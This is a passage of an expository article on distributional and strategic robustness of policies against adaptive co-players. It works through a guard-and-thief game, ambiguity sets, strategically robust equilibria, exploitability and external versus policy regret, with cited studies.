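# Distributional robustness and strategic robustness against adaptive co-players

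## Policies, co-players and the situations a policy is trained on

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, possibly a random one, in each situation or after each history of play. It is distributionally robust if it performs well across a whole set of conditions that its designers fixed before they chose it (formally, a set of probability distributions called the ambiguity set). It is strategically robust if it performs well when other agents, called co-players, choose their behaviour in response to it. Co-players may be opponents, partners or something in between. The distinction matters for any policy that people train on past data or in simulation and then use among others with aims of their own, such as a bidding program in a repeated auction or a patrol schedule. The question is whether a policy that does well in every situation its designers prepared it for will also do well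 with co-players who react to it.

Most of the definitions use a small example. Each night a guard watches either the north door or the south door of a building, and a thief tries one of them. If the thief tries the guarded door, the guard loses nothing. If the thief tries the unguarded door, the guard loses 3 at the north door and 1 at the south door, where the goods are worth less.

| Guard's loss | Thief tries north | Thief tries south |
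|---|---|---|
| Guard watches north | 0 | 1 |
| Guard watches south | 3 | 0 |

Write $p$ for the probability that the guard watches north and $q$ for the probability that the thief tries north. Neither sees the other's choice for the night, so the guard's expected loss is

$$L(p,q) = 3(1-p)q + p(1-q).$$

### One agent and chance

The theory of sequential choice starts with an agent who faces nothing but chance. A Markov decision process, as Grand-Clément sets it out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, rewards $r(s,a,s')$ and a distribution $p_0$ over starting states. The current state and action settle the odds of the next state, and earlier history adds nothing. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value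 of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

A policy may depend on everything the agent has observed so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic one involves no randomness. David Blackwell proved that when an agent faces no other players and there are finitely many states and actions, some policy that is both stationary and deterministic is optimal from every starting state. Neyman gives the argument in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*.

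### Several agents

A Markov game, known by the older name stochastic game, has several players. Each player $i$ has an action set and a reward function $r_i$, and the next state depends on all the players' actions. Each player also has their own value $V_i$, which depends on everyone's policy. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, trace the model to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley and call it the first general dynamic model of a game. The guard and the thief play one of the smallest possible Markov games, with one state and one step.

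A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's reward is always the negative of the other's, $r_2 = -r_1$, and general-sum when the rewards need not be related in any particular way. From here on, we assume that the thief gains exactly what the guard loses, so the guard's game is zero-sum.

A best response is the policy that does best for a player while the others hold their policies, written $\pi_{-i}$, fixed:

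$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Suppose the thief goes north 20% of the time. The guard then loses an average of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ a night by watching north and $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ by watching south. Mixing the two gives an average loss between these, so the guard's best response is to watch south every night.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so that $\pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i})$ for every $i$. "Always south" and the 20% thief are not a Nash equilibrium, because a thief who learned the guard's policy would go north every night.

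### Holding the co-player fixed

The calculation for the 20% thief treated him as if he were weather. That is legitimate, and it works in any Markov game: once the co-players commit to stationary policies, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes the construction out. At each state, take the probability of every combination of actions the co-players might choose, and average the transition probabilities over those combinations:

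$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

If we average the rewards in the same way, the co-players' behaviour becomes part of the transition probabilities, and an optimal policy for the resulting decision process is exactly a best response to them. We can use any single-agent learning method to find it.

Blackwell's result also applies to this decision process, so there is always a deterministic best response to a fixed co-player. In the guard's game, training against a fixed thief can therefore produce a guard who stands at the same door every night, and a predictable guard is the easiest kind for a thief to exploit.

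A co-player that reacts still counts as fixed if the rule behind its reactions stays the same. For example, a thief might always try whichever of two doors the guard left unwatched the night before. If the state includes last night's door, the guard again faces a decision process, and can catch the thief every time by alternating between the doors. Garrido-Merchán states the general version for co-players with a finite internal memory, where the memory becomes part of the state. If the player cannot observe that memory, the problem becomes a partially observable decision process, which is harder to solve but still has only one agent.

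The reduction fails when the thief's rule itself changes. If the thief works out that the guard alternates, he will start trying the door that the guard watched the night before. The guard then loses 3 one night and 1 the next, an average of 2, with a policy that was flawless against the old rule. Even a small change in the rule can be enough. If the thief goes north with probability $q$, the guard's expected loss is $3q$ when watching south and $1-q$ when watching north, so the best response switches from south to north once $q$ passes one quarter. At $q = 0.3$, for example, the expected loss is 0.9 when watching south and 0.7 when watching north.

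The co-player's rule can change during training, when several agents learn at once, or after deployment. Garrido-Merchán notes that when it changes during training, the averaged transition probabilities and rewards drift from episode to episode, so Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, loses its guarantee of convergence. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it came from a combination of policies that the agents no longer use. A change after deployment happens when, for example, a thief studies the trained guard for a month and then chooses a door. In that case, the response map, which is the function from each deployed policy to the co-player's response, may be stable, but the guard's training data came from a thief who was responding to a different policy or to none at all.

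### Planning for the worst co-player

One way out is to stop predicting the co-player. Williams (1954), in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a primer for lay readers, has each player assume that the opponent will find out the chosen strategy and make the best countermove. He calls game theory "a conservative theory" on this account, since it gives the enemy no credit for ignorance or stupidity. The policy that comes out of such reasoning is the maximin policy, the one whose worst result over all co-player policies is as good as possible. Its guaranteed result is the maximin value

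$$\underline{V}_i = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

Sometimes a single fixed choice achieves this. Williams imagines a couple choosing a camp site at a road junction. The husband, who likes altitude, picks the east–west road, and the wife, who dislikes it, picks the north–south one. He can guarantee a site at 3,000 feet or higher and she can guarantee one at 3,000 feet or lower, so both can announce their roads in advance without losing anything. Williams then raises one junction from 2,000 feet to 6,000, and the guarantees no longer match. The husband can still guarantee only 3,000 feet or higher, while the wife can now guarantee only 5,000 feet or lower.

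The guard's game has a similar gap. If the guard must make a fixed choice, north is safer, with a worst-case loss of 1 compared with 3 for south. The thief can't guarantee himself more than 0 by committing to one door. This leaves a gap between 0 and 1, which randomising closes. If the guard watches north with probability $p$, a thief who goes north takes $3(1-p)$ on average and one who goes south takes $p$. The larger of these amounts is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 3/4$, where the guard's average loss is 0.75 against any thief. The guard can't guarantee a smaller loss, because a thief who goes north with probability $1/4$ takes 0.75 on average whichever door the guard watches.

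The two calculations give the same number because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a two-player zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them, and this number is the value of the game. The Nash equilibria are then exactly the pairs of maximin policies, here $p = 3/4$ with $q = 1/4$. The guard could publish the figure of three quarters without harm, as long as tonight's door stays secret.

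The maximin guard is safer, but it loses 0.75 to every thief, including incompetent ones. Against the 20% thief, that is only 0.15 more than "always south" would lose.

Exploitability measures the opposite risk. In a zero-sum game it is the distance by which a policy's worst result falls short of the maximin value:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_i) = \underline{V}_i - \min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

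"Always south" can lose 3 when a loss of 0.75 was attainable, so its exploitability is 2.25. The exploitability of "always north" is only 0.25. Yet "always south" does better against the 20% thief, and the guard would find no reason to avoid it in the record of those nights.

The problem can be harder to see in longer games. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of a zero-sum game that alternates between two states, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first state is matching pennies, where the row player wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the second, the row player's payoffs are 0 and 3 for the first action and 2 and −1 for the second. In both states, the row player takes the first action 80% of the time and the column player takes it 25% of the time. The row player's return from the first state is then 6.71, while the value of the game from that state is 4.74. The row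 policy appears to do better than optimal play, but only because the column player plays badly. If the column player best-responds instead, the row policy earns −0.6 on each visit to the first state and 0.4 on each visit to the second, for a return of about −1.26. That is 6 below the value of the game, so a policy with a logged return of 6.71 has an exploitability of 6. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a return from training describes the pair of policies and cannot be credited to either one.

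The reduction is also useful for measuring exploitability. If researchers freeze the policy under test, its opponent faces an ordinary decision process. In a small game, they can compute the opponent's best response exactly. In a large one, they train an opponent and measure how much it wins, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability if the training falls short of a best response.

Much of this holds only in zero-sum games. In the stag hunt, a standard general-sum example, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for the hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 1. Hare is the maximin choice, but a hunter whose partner is set on the stag does better to hunt it too, so both hunting the stag is an equilibrium. Maximin play and equilibrium play can differ when players' interests overlap, and planning for the worst partner may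 forgo the gains from a good one. For such games, Garrido-Merchán replaces exploitability with NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by unilaterally switching policy.

### What the training data contain

The last term, coverage, is the extent to which training data contain the situations that matter for a policy's performance. Which situations matter depends on which states play reaches. According to Grand-Clément's notes, a policy that is optimal for a given starting distribution need not act sensibly in states that it never reaches from there. These gaps are harmless when chance is the only other influence on play, but they hurt the policy's performance when a co-player can steer play into one of those states.

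The guard can fail simply because of gaps in coverage. If the thief went south on every night in the logbook, the log contains nothing about what an unguarded north door costs, so a guard who learns from it has no reason to worry about north. But suppose the log covers a hundred nights with the 20% thief, during which the guard watched each door half the time. All four cells of the table should then appear, the costly one about ten times. The guard can learn every cost correctly and will still conclude that south is the door to watch. That conclusion depends on this thief going north one night in five, and the next thief can choose a different frequency.

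## Robustness to a set of distributions

One way to allow for a change in the thief's frequency is to plan for a range of frequencies instead of the single one in the logbook. The general method is distributionally robust optimisation. The designer picks an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ of probability distributions and looks for the policy whose expected result is best under whichever member of the set is worst for it:

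$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{D\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[v(\pi,x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is whatever the designer is unsure about, such as the door the thief will try, and $v(\pi,x)$ is the result. If the set contains only one distribution, the designer maximises an expected value as usual. If it contains every possible distribution, the designer plans for the worst possible $x$.

### The guard and a range of thieves

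Suppose the logbook covers a hundred nights and the thief went north on twenty of them. The standard error of this estimate is four percentage points, so the guard might plan for any north share within one standard error, from 16% to 24%. The whole range lies below one quarter, the share at which the guard's best response switches, so "always south" is the best policy against every thief in it. With this policy, the guard's average loss is highest against the 24% thief, at 0.72 a night, and is guaranteed not to exceed that as long as the thief stays in the range.

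The method doesn't assume one fixed distribution, although people sometimes object that it does, because the worst member of the set can change with the policy. The 24% thief is the worst one for a guard who always watches south, while the 16% thief is the worst for a guard who always watches north, with a loss of 0.84. The designer fixes the set's members in advance, so a change of policy can change which thief in the range does the most damage, but it can't add a thief who goes north every night. A real thief who learns that the guard always stands at the south door will go north every night, and the guard will lose 3 a night.

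Now suppose the guard is more cautious and allows for two standard errors on either side, a range of 12% to 28%. If $p$ is below three quarters, the worst thief is at the top of the range, and the loss is $0.84 - 0.12p$, which falls as the guard watches north more often. If $p$ is above three quarters, the worst thief is at the bottom, and the loss is $0.36 + 0.52p$, which rises with $p$. The lowest worst-case loss is 0.75, at $p = 3/4$. This is the maximin policy from the previous section, and its loss is 0.75 against every thief, including those outside the range.

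| North shares in the set | Robust policy | Guaranteed loss within the set | Loss to a thief who best-responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% to 24% | Always south | 0.72 | 3 |
| 12% to 28% | North three nights in four, at random | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 30% to 40% | Always north | 0.70 | 1 |

The switch comes at 25% because that is the thief's equilibrium share, against which every policy loses 0.75. Once the set includes that thief, no policy can guarantee a smaller loss, so the maximin policy is optimal. By the same argument, the maximin policy is optimal in any two-player zero-sum game when the ambiguity set contains an equilibrium policy of the opponent, though other policies may be optimal too. For example, if the range stops at exactly 25%, "always south" also guarantees a loss of at most 0.75 within it, so an algorithm that solves the problem could return either policy.

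More data gives a more precise estimate of what the thief used to do, but it can also leave the building more exposed if he changes his habits. After four hundred nights with the same 20% share, the standard error is two points, so even the cautious range shrinks to 16% to 24%, and the guard goes back to standing at the south door every night.

### How designers build the set

An interval is enough for two doors, but most problems need a more general construction. A common choice is to take every distribution within some distance of an estimate. Bauso, Gao and Tembine (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Games*, use an f-divergence, which compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For an estimate $m$ and a convex function $f$, their set contains every distribution $\tilde m$ with

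$$\sum_x m(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\tilde m(x)}{m(x)}\right) - f(1) \le \rho.$$

A virtual player, nature, distorts $m$ into $\tilde m$ with limited effort $\rho$. If $f(t)=t^2$, the effort is the chi-squared divergence, and the ball of radius 0.01 around a thief who steals 20% of the time covers theft rates from 16% to 24%.

Divergences of this kind have a weakness when the data omit a possible action. If the thief went south on every night in the log, the estimated probability of north is zero, and reweighting cannot make it positive. A chi-squared ball around that estimate therefore contains only the thief who always goes south, however large the radius. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) reject the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another member of the family, because it likewise gives no protection against actions that the estimate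 leaves out.

They use an optimal transport distance instead. The designer sets a distance between each pair of actions. To turn one distribution into another, probability has to move between actions, and the distance between the two distributions is the smallest possible total of probability moved times the distance it moves. With two doors one unit apart, moving four percentage points of probability gives a distance of 0.04, so the transport ball of radius 0.04 around 20% runs from 16% to 24%. If the log contains only south, a ball of the same size around it includes thieves who go north up to 4% of the time. With three or more actions, the designer can also set smaller distances between similar actions, so that the set allows larger shifts between them than between dissimilar ones.

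Other sets are defined by moment conditions. The designer fixes the mean and variance, for example, and admits every distribution that matches them. Lanzetti and colleagues point out that many distributions can share the same few moments, so such a set doesn't shrink to a single distribution even when the moments must match exactly. Designers can also list groups, such as three known kinds of burglar, and admit every mixture of them. A mixture's expected loss is the weighted average of the losses on each group, so no mixture is worse than the worst single group. The robust policy is therefore the one with the lowest loss on its worst group, and kinds of burglar that nobody listed don't affect the choice of policy.

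Different parts of a problem can be uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (Loizou, 2015) applies the method to games whose players are unsure of the payoff matrix, and Bauso and colleagues apply it to an unknown state of nature. In both models, the ambiguity set covers something no player controls, and each player takes the others' equilibrium choices as given. In robust Markov decision processes, discussed in a later section, the set contains possible transition probabilities.

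### Averaging over varied environments

Training in many environments is not the same as distributionally robust optimisation, even if the environments cover the whole ambiguity set. Engineers who train robots in simulation often draw the friction, the lighting or the weight of an object at random for each episode. This is domain randomisation. In its usual form, the objective is the average result,

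$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{D\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[v(\pi,x)\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the designer's distribution over environments. A poor result in one environment can make up for itself elsewhere.

Suppose the guard trains against thieves whose north shares are spread evenly between 0% and 40%, and can't tell one thief from another. The loss is linear in $q$, so only the average share, 20%, matters. The best policy is again "always south", with an average loss of 0.6. This guard loses 1.2 a night to the 40% thieves, but the training included enough harmless thieves to outweigh them. The distributionally robust policy for the same range is the maximin one, with a loss of 0.75 to every thief.

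A guard who meets the same thief every night and remembers what happened could do better. Domain randomisation can then produce a policy that works out which thief it is facing and adjusts. But the policy learns to do this for the thieves in the training range, each of whom keeps his share fixed whatever the guard does.

### Ambiguity about what other players do

In the guard's example, the ambiguity set describes the behaviour of another player, and its centre comes from past data. Lanzetti and colleagues put the centre at the equilibrium itself. They define a strategically robust equilibrium as a set of policies $\bar\pi$ in which every player $i$ satisfies

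$$\bar\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i}\;\min_{\sigma\in\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\pi_{-i})} V_i(\pi_i,\sigma),$$

where $\mathcal{B}_\varepsilon(\bar\pi_{-i})$ is the transport ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the other players' equilibrium behaviour. Each player expects the others to play roughly as predicted and prepares for the worst small departure. At $\varepsilon=0$ the ball contains only the prediction, and the definition is that of a Nash equilibrium. When $\varepsilon$ is large enough for the ball to contain everything, each player uses a maximin policy.

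They prove that such equilibria exist under the same conditions as Nash equilibria in mixed strategies and that, for finite games, approximating one belongs to the same complexity class as approximating a Nash equilibrium. It helps that the inner minimum can be rewritten as a simpler problem, in which an imaginary adversary may replace the co-players' actions with any others but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance between the original and replacement actions.

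Their main example has a self-driving car approaching a father and daughter at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family carelessly steps into the road, the car loses 50 and the family loses 100. If both sides use maximin policies, the car stops and the family waits, so neither makes progress. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0.11 and 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for the car to decelerate and the family to wait. If just 3% of families cross when they should wait, decelerating gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining speed, with less variation. The thresholds depend on the payoffs that Lanzetti and colleagues chose, but the example shows a sensible outcome that both Nash equilibrium and maximin exclude.

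They also found that caution can raise everyone's payoff. In the inspection game, an agent chooses whether to work or shirk, and a principal chooses whether to inspect. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Principal inspects | Principal doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Agent works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the agent shirks half the time and the principal inspects half the time. The agent's payoff is 5 and the principal's is −2.5. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and each player's two actions are one unit apart, the agent prepares for inspection to be ten percentage points more frequent than predicted, and the principal does the same for shirking. The agent is then indifferent between their two actions when the predicted frequency of inspection is 40%, and the principal is indifferent when the predicted frequency of shirking is 40%. So in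 equilibrium the agent shirks 40% of the time and the principal inspects 40% of the time. Both do better, with payoffs of 5.4 for the agent and −1.4 for the principal. Lanzetti and colleagues call this "coordination via robustification" and report similar gains in a free-rider game and a traffic game.

The gain from robustness goes to the players, and outsiders may be worse off. When two robust firms choose how much to produce, each plans as if its rival will make $\varepsilon$ more than predicted. Both firms therefore cut output, which raises the price for consumers. Profits rise, at least for moderate values of $\varepsilon$, because total output is closer to what a monopolist would choose.

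Their use of "strategically robust" is narrower than the sense defined at the start. A player's ambiguity set stays around the predicted behaviour of the others and doesn't move when that player considers a different policy. The guarantee therefore covers co-players who stray a little from the prediction, but a full response to the deployed policy can fall well outside the set. In the inspection game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the principal is guaranteed at least −2.5 as long as the agent shirks no more than half the time. But an agent who knows that the principal inspects only 40% of the time earns 6 by always shirking, compared with 5.4 in the equilibrium, and the principal then gets −8. Against the same agent, the principal would have got −7.5 with the ordinary Nash policy of inspecting half the time, and −5 by inspecting every time. The added caution has made the principal inspect less,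 which slightly increases the loss from an agent who always shirks.

None of this arises in two-player zero-sum games, where the strategically robust equilibria coincide with the Nash and maximin policies for every $\varepsilon$. For the guard, the ball would be centred on the thief's equilibrium share of 25%, which is where the answer switches, so even the smallest ball extends past that point. A guard who draws a narrow range around 20% gets a different answer because that range is centred on the logbook's figure instead of the equilibrium share.

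### What security costs

A guard who suspects that the thief will keep to his old habits, but isn't sure, may want a policy between "always south" and the maximin policy. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) developed a method for finding such policies in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* and tested it on two-player Texas hold'em poker. They solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow a fixed model with probability $w$ and otherwise plays freely. The player's policy in the solution is called a restricted Nash response. It is a best response to the model when $w=1$ and an equilibrium policy when $w=0$. In their poker experiments, these responses still exploited the modelled opponent and were much less exploitable than best responses.

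This too is distributionally robust optimisation. Its set contains every mixture that puts weight $w$ on the model and $1-w$ on any other behaviour. If the thief in the model goes north 20% of the time, the highest north share in the set is $0.2w + (1-w)$, which falls to 25% when $w$ is 93.75%. So the guard should stand at the south door every night only if the chance that the thief sticks to his habits is greater than about 94%.

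Each $p$ up to three quarters gives a possible compromise, in which the guard loses $0.6 + 0.2p$ to the 20% thief and at most $3(1-p)$ to any thief.

| Chance that the guard watches north | Loss to the 20% thief | Loss to the worst thief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 1/4 | 0.65 | 2.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Each additional 0.01 that the guard gives up against the familiar thief reduces the worst-case loss by 0.15. Because this rate is constant throughout the table, a restricted Nash response jumps from one end to the other when the assumed probability of facing the familiar thief crosses 93.75%. In larger games the rate usually varies, and the first small sacrifices tend to give the most protection.

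Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *FormulaZero*, measured a loss of this sort in car racing. They used self-play, in which a program races against versions of itself, to produce a varied library of driving styles. During a race, the car assigns a probability to each style its rival might be using. It scores its plans against the worst set of probabilities within a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$ around these. They simulated 40 two-lap races against each of ten rivals at several radii, first with the probabilities held constant and then with the car updating them as it observed its rival. In the races without updating, they counted how often the cars came within half a second of a collision at their current speeds.

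| $\rho/8$ | Readings under half a second | Wins without updating | Wins with updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.9% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 5.8% | 49.8% | 59.0% |

Without updating, the most robust car had fewer close calls than the least robust one but won about ten percentage points fewer races. Most of the safety gain was already present at a radius of 0.2, and close calls were slightly more common at the larger radius. Updating brought the win rate back to where it started. But Sinha and colleagues also note that updating makes the car more aggressive, so we can't conclude from these figures that it kept all of the added safety while recovering the wins.

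They also raced the car against two hand-designed rivals that were not in the library. At the highest robustness, updating raised the win rate from 48% to 72% against one and from 57% to 74% against the other. This is encouraging evidence that updating helps against unfamiliar rivals, though only two were tested.

However, the rivals in the tests of updating never changed how they drove, even after the car had identified them, which took about 15 seconds in simulation. A rival that understood the procedure could drive in one style until the car's belief settled and then switch. Sinha and colleagues say they designed the method to adjust short-term plans to uncertainty about the opponent "rather than provide worst-case guarantees", and the experiments support that more modest use.

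### Shifts outside the set

Aggarwal and How (2026) state in *Beyond Bayesian Nash* that distributional guarantees hold for distributions in the ambiguity set and may fail for strategic shifts outside it. They study a capture-the-flag game in which a Blue team searches a network for a flag whose location only the Red team knows. Suppose there are three possible locations, and Blue estimates their probabilities as 60%, 10% and 30%. If Red can influence where the flag goes, the true probabilities might be 0%, 5% and 95%. If the locations are each one unit from the others, a transport ball around Blue's estimate would need a radius of 0.65 to include this shift. No distribution is more than 0.9 from the estimate, so a ball of that size gives up most of the information in it.

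They propose a set with a different shape, which keeps rare locations rare and lets probability move freely among the others. For example, if five locations have estimated probabilities of 35%, 35%, 15%, 3% and 12%, and the threshold is 12%, the third may rise from 15% to 100%, but neither of the last two may exceed 12%. Holding Red's strategy fixed, Blue minimises its worst expected regret over this set, where regret is the shortfall from what Blue could have earned by knowing the location.

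Aggarwal and How compare this rule with ordinary distributionally robust optimisation in a three-location game, using the same set of distributions for both. The regret-based policy has a higher average payoff across the set (0.735 against 0.696) but a lower worst-case payoff (0.435 against 0.627). The choice of objective therefore matters even when designers agree on which distributions to include.

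The new guarantee also covers only the distributions in its set. Aggarwal and How defend the cap on rare locations by citing terrain and other physical constraints, which would limit Red as well. If Red can put the flag anywhere, a location that Blue considers unlikely is an attractive hiding place, but the cap excludes distributions in which Red uses it most of the time.

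## Robustness to co-players who respond

Red may choose where to hide the flag after studying Blue's search plan. To prepare for this, Blue needs the response map $R$, which gives Red's behaviour $R(\pi)$ in answer to each plan $\pi$. The quantity that matters to the designer is

$$V(\pi, R(\pi)),$$

the value of the policy against the behaviour it provokes.

A log kept under a single policy gives only one point of the response map. Suppose the guard has watched north three nights in four for a year, and the thief went north on 20% of nights. A thief with fixed habits could produce this record, and so could one who knows the guard's policy, because under that policy both doors give him the same average gain. If the guard switches to always watching south, its loss falls to 0.6 against the first thief and rises to 3 against the second. More nights under the old policy won't distinguish the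 two.

### Four kinds of response

Co-players differ in what they can find out about a policy and in how much effort they can spend on answering it.

| Response | What the co-player knows | What it wants | What it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to an observed policy | The policy, but not the outcome of its random choices | Its own highest payoff | Working out the best reply before it acts |
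| Learning between encounters | The results of earlier encounters | A high payoff over the whole series | Many encounters, some of them bad |
| Adaptation within an encounter | What has happened since the encounter began | A high payoff in this encounter | A few moves spent on finding out |
| Training against a frozen copy | Whatever it can learn by playing the copy | Whatever its trainers reward, often the policy's failure | Many practice games with nothing at stake |

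If a co-player observes a policy and best-responds to it, the problem becomes a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other replies. The first player's payoff when both play optimally is called the Stackelberg value. Governments are in roughly this position when they publish tax rates and citizens decide where to live.

A thief who learns between encounters can exploit the guard's policy without knowing it, by trying both doors and comparing the takings, but smaller weaknesses take longer to find. Against a guard who always watches south, one attempt at each door is enough. If the guard watches north 70% of the time, going north yields an average of 0.9 a night and going south 0.7. The takings vary so much that the thief would need about 210 attempts at each door before the expected difference was twice its standard error. A slightly exploitable policy may therefore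 be safe for a long time from a thief who can learn only from his own attempts.

Adaptation within an encounter matters when the encounter has several steps. For example, a guard might make five rounds in a night while the thief watches the first two from across the street. The thief's rule for choosing a door based on what he sees is a policy that depends on history. A worst case over all such policies therefore covers him, but a worst case over thieves who choose the north door a fixed share of the time does not.

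Researchers measure exploitability in large games by training an opponent against a frozen copy of the agent, and some real opponents can train this way too. For example, a burglar can buy the alarm system that a house uses and practise on it at home. A later section covers experiments with such opponents.

### When worst-case planning is enough

Suppose the designer's ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every behaviour the co-player could adopt. Then $R(\pi)$ is always a member of it, so for every policy

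$$V(\pi,R(\pi)) \;\ge\; \min_{\sigma\in\mathcal{U}} V(\pi,\sigma).$$

The worst-case guarantee therefore holds against any co-player who responds, whatever its aims and however well it reasons. If the set contains only the available behaviours, and the co-player best-responds with aims exactly opposed to the designer's, it picks the member worst for $\pi$. The two sides of the inequality are then equal for every $\pi$, so distributional and strategic robustness are the same objective and the maximin policy is optimal for both.

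This argument assumes that the policy is secure against every available response, that the co-player's aims are opposed to the designer's, that nothing carries over between encounters, and that the designer has found the true worst case.

Even the maximin guard may have planned for a set of responses that leaves out one the thief can use. If the building also has an unguarded skylight over goods worth 2, a thief who finds it takes 2 every night.

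If the players' aims aren't opposed, the guarantee still holds but may be a poor guide to choosing a policy. In the inspection game from the previous section, the principal's maximin policy is to inspect every time, which guarantees −5. An agent who sees this policy will choose to work, so the principal gets 0. Inspecting 51% of the time would also make working the agent's best response, and the principal would get 2.45. The maximin calculation ranks this policy lower because it evaluates each policy as if the agent would shirk just to hurt the principal.

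When one encounter affects the next, the worst case for a single encounter can understate the loss over several. Suppose a thief who gets in at the south door also finds a floor plan that doubles the guard's losses the following night. If the floor plan had no effect, a guard who watches north with probability 3/4 each night would expect to lose at most 1.5 over two nights. But a thief who goes south on the first night gains an expected 0.75 and raises the next night's expected loss from 0.75 to about 1.31, for a total of 2.06. The guard can reduce the worst expected total to 1.86 by watching north only 63% of the time on the first night. The designer has to treat the two nights as one longer encounter to find this policy.

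Finally, a search for the worst case may stop before finding it. For example, a guard might alternate between the doors, and the designer might test this policy only against thieves who stick to one door. The worst of these thieves goes north every night and takes 1.5 on average, but a thief who has noticed the alternation takes 2. The reported guarantee then overstates the policy's true guarantee by the extra loss the search missed, which is 0.5 here.

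### External regret and policy regret

When encounters are linked, a player can't judge an action by its immediate payoff alone, because the action also affects how the co-player behaves later. There are two common ways to score a sequence of actions with hindsight, and only one of them takes this into account. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the player's payoff in round $t$, given everything the player has done so far. External regret is

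$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right],$$

and policy regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[u_t(a,\dots,a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right].$$

External regret compares the player's total with what a fixed action would have earned if the co-player had still reacted to the player's original actions. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this is "not a feasible situation", since nobody can play one sequence of actions while the co-player reacts to another. Their replacement, policy regret, compares the player's total with what the fixed action would have earned if the player had used it from the start and the co-player had reacted to it.

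In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can have no external regret and still earn far less than it could have. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the co-player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Constant cooperation against that same sequence of co-player moves would have earned only 3, so the player has no external regret. But if the player had cooperated throughout, the co-player would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 300.

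| Player's behaviour | Total earned | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The constant cooperator has an external regret of 200 because defecting every time against 100 cooperative moves would have scored 500. Tit-for-tat would never have cooperated 100 times with a constant defector. De Farias and Megiddo use the same game in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* to explain why algorithms that minimise external regret learn to defect. Defection scores higher against any fixed sequence of moves, and these algorithms don't account for how their own moves affect the co-player's.

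Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some opponents, every sequence of actions with low external regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. Tit-for-tat is one such opponent. Each act of cooperation adds 1 or 2 to the player's regret at not having defected throughout, so a player with little external regret must defect in nearly every round. Tit-for-tat then defects in nearly every round too, and the player averages about 1 per round instead of the 3 it would get by always cooperating.

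The game in their own explanation is less convincing. The player gets 1/2 for repeating an action used in both of the last two rounds, 1 for changing after two identical actions, and 0 whenever the last two actions differ. They take constant play to be the best option, but a player who changes action every second round alternates between payoffs of 1 and 0. This gives the same average as constant play and also has no external regret.

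They also have a more hopeful result for opponents who pursue their own payoffs. If both players use stable algorithms with low external regret, both will also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves has little effect on what it does next, and several standard methods qualify. However, their version of policy regret considers changes to only the player's most recent $m$ actions, and for the standard methods $m$ must be small compared with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this means far fewer than 100 actions. If a principal starts inspecting more often, a slow-learning agent may take longer than that to start working, and the comparison then leaves out the benefit.

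### Learning how a co-player responds

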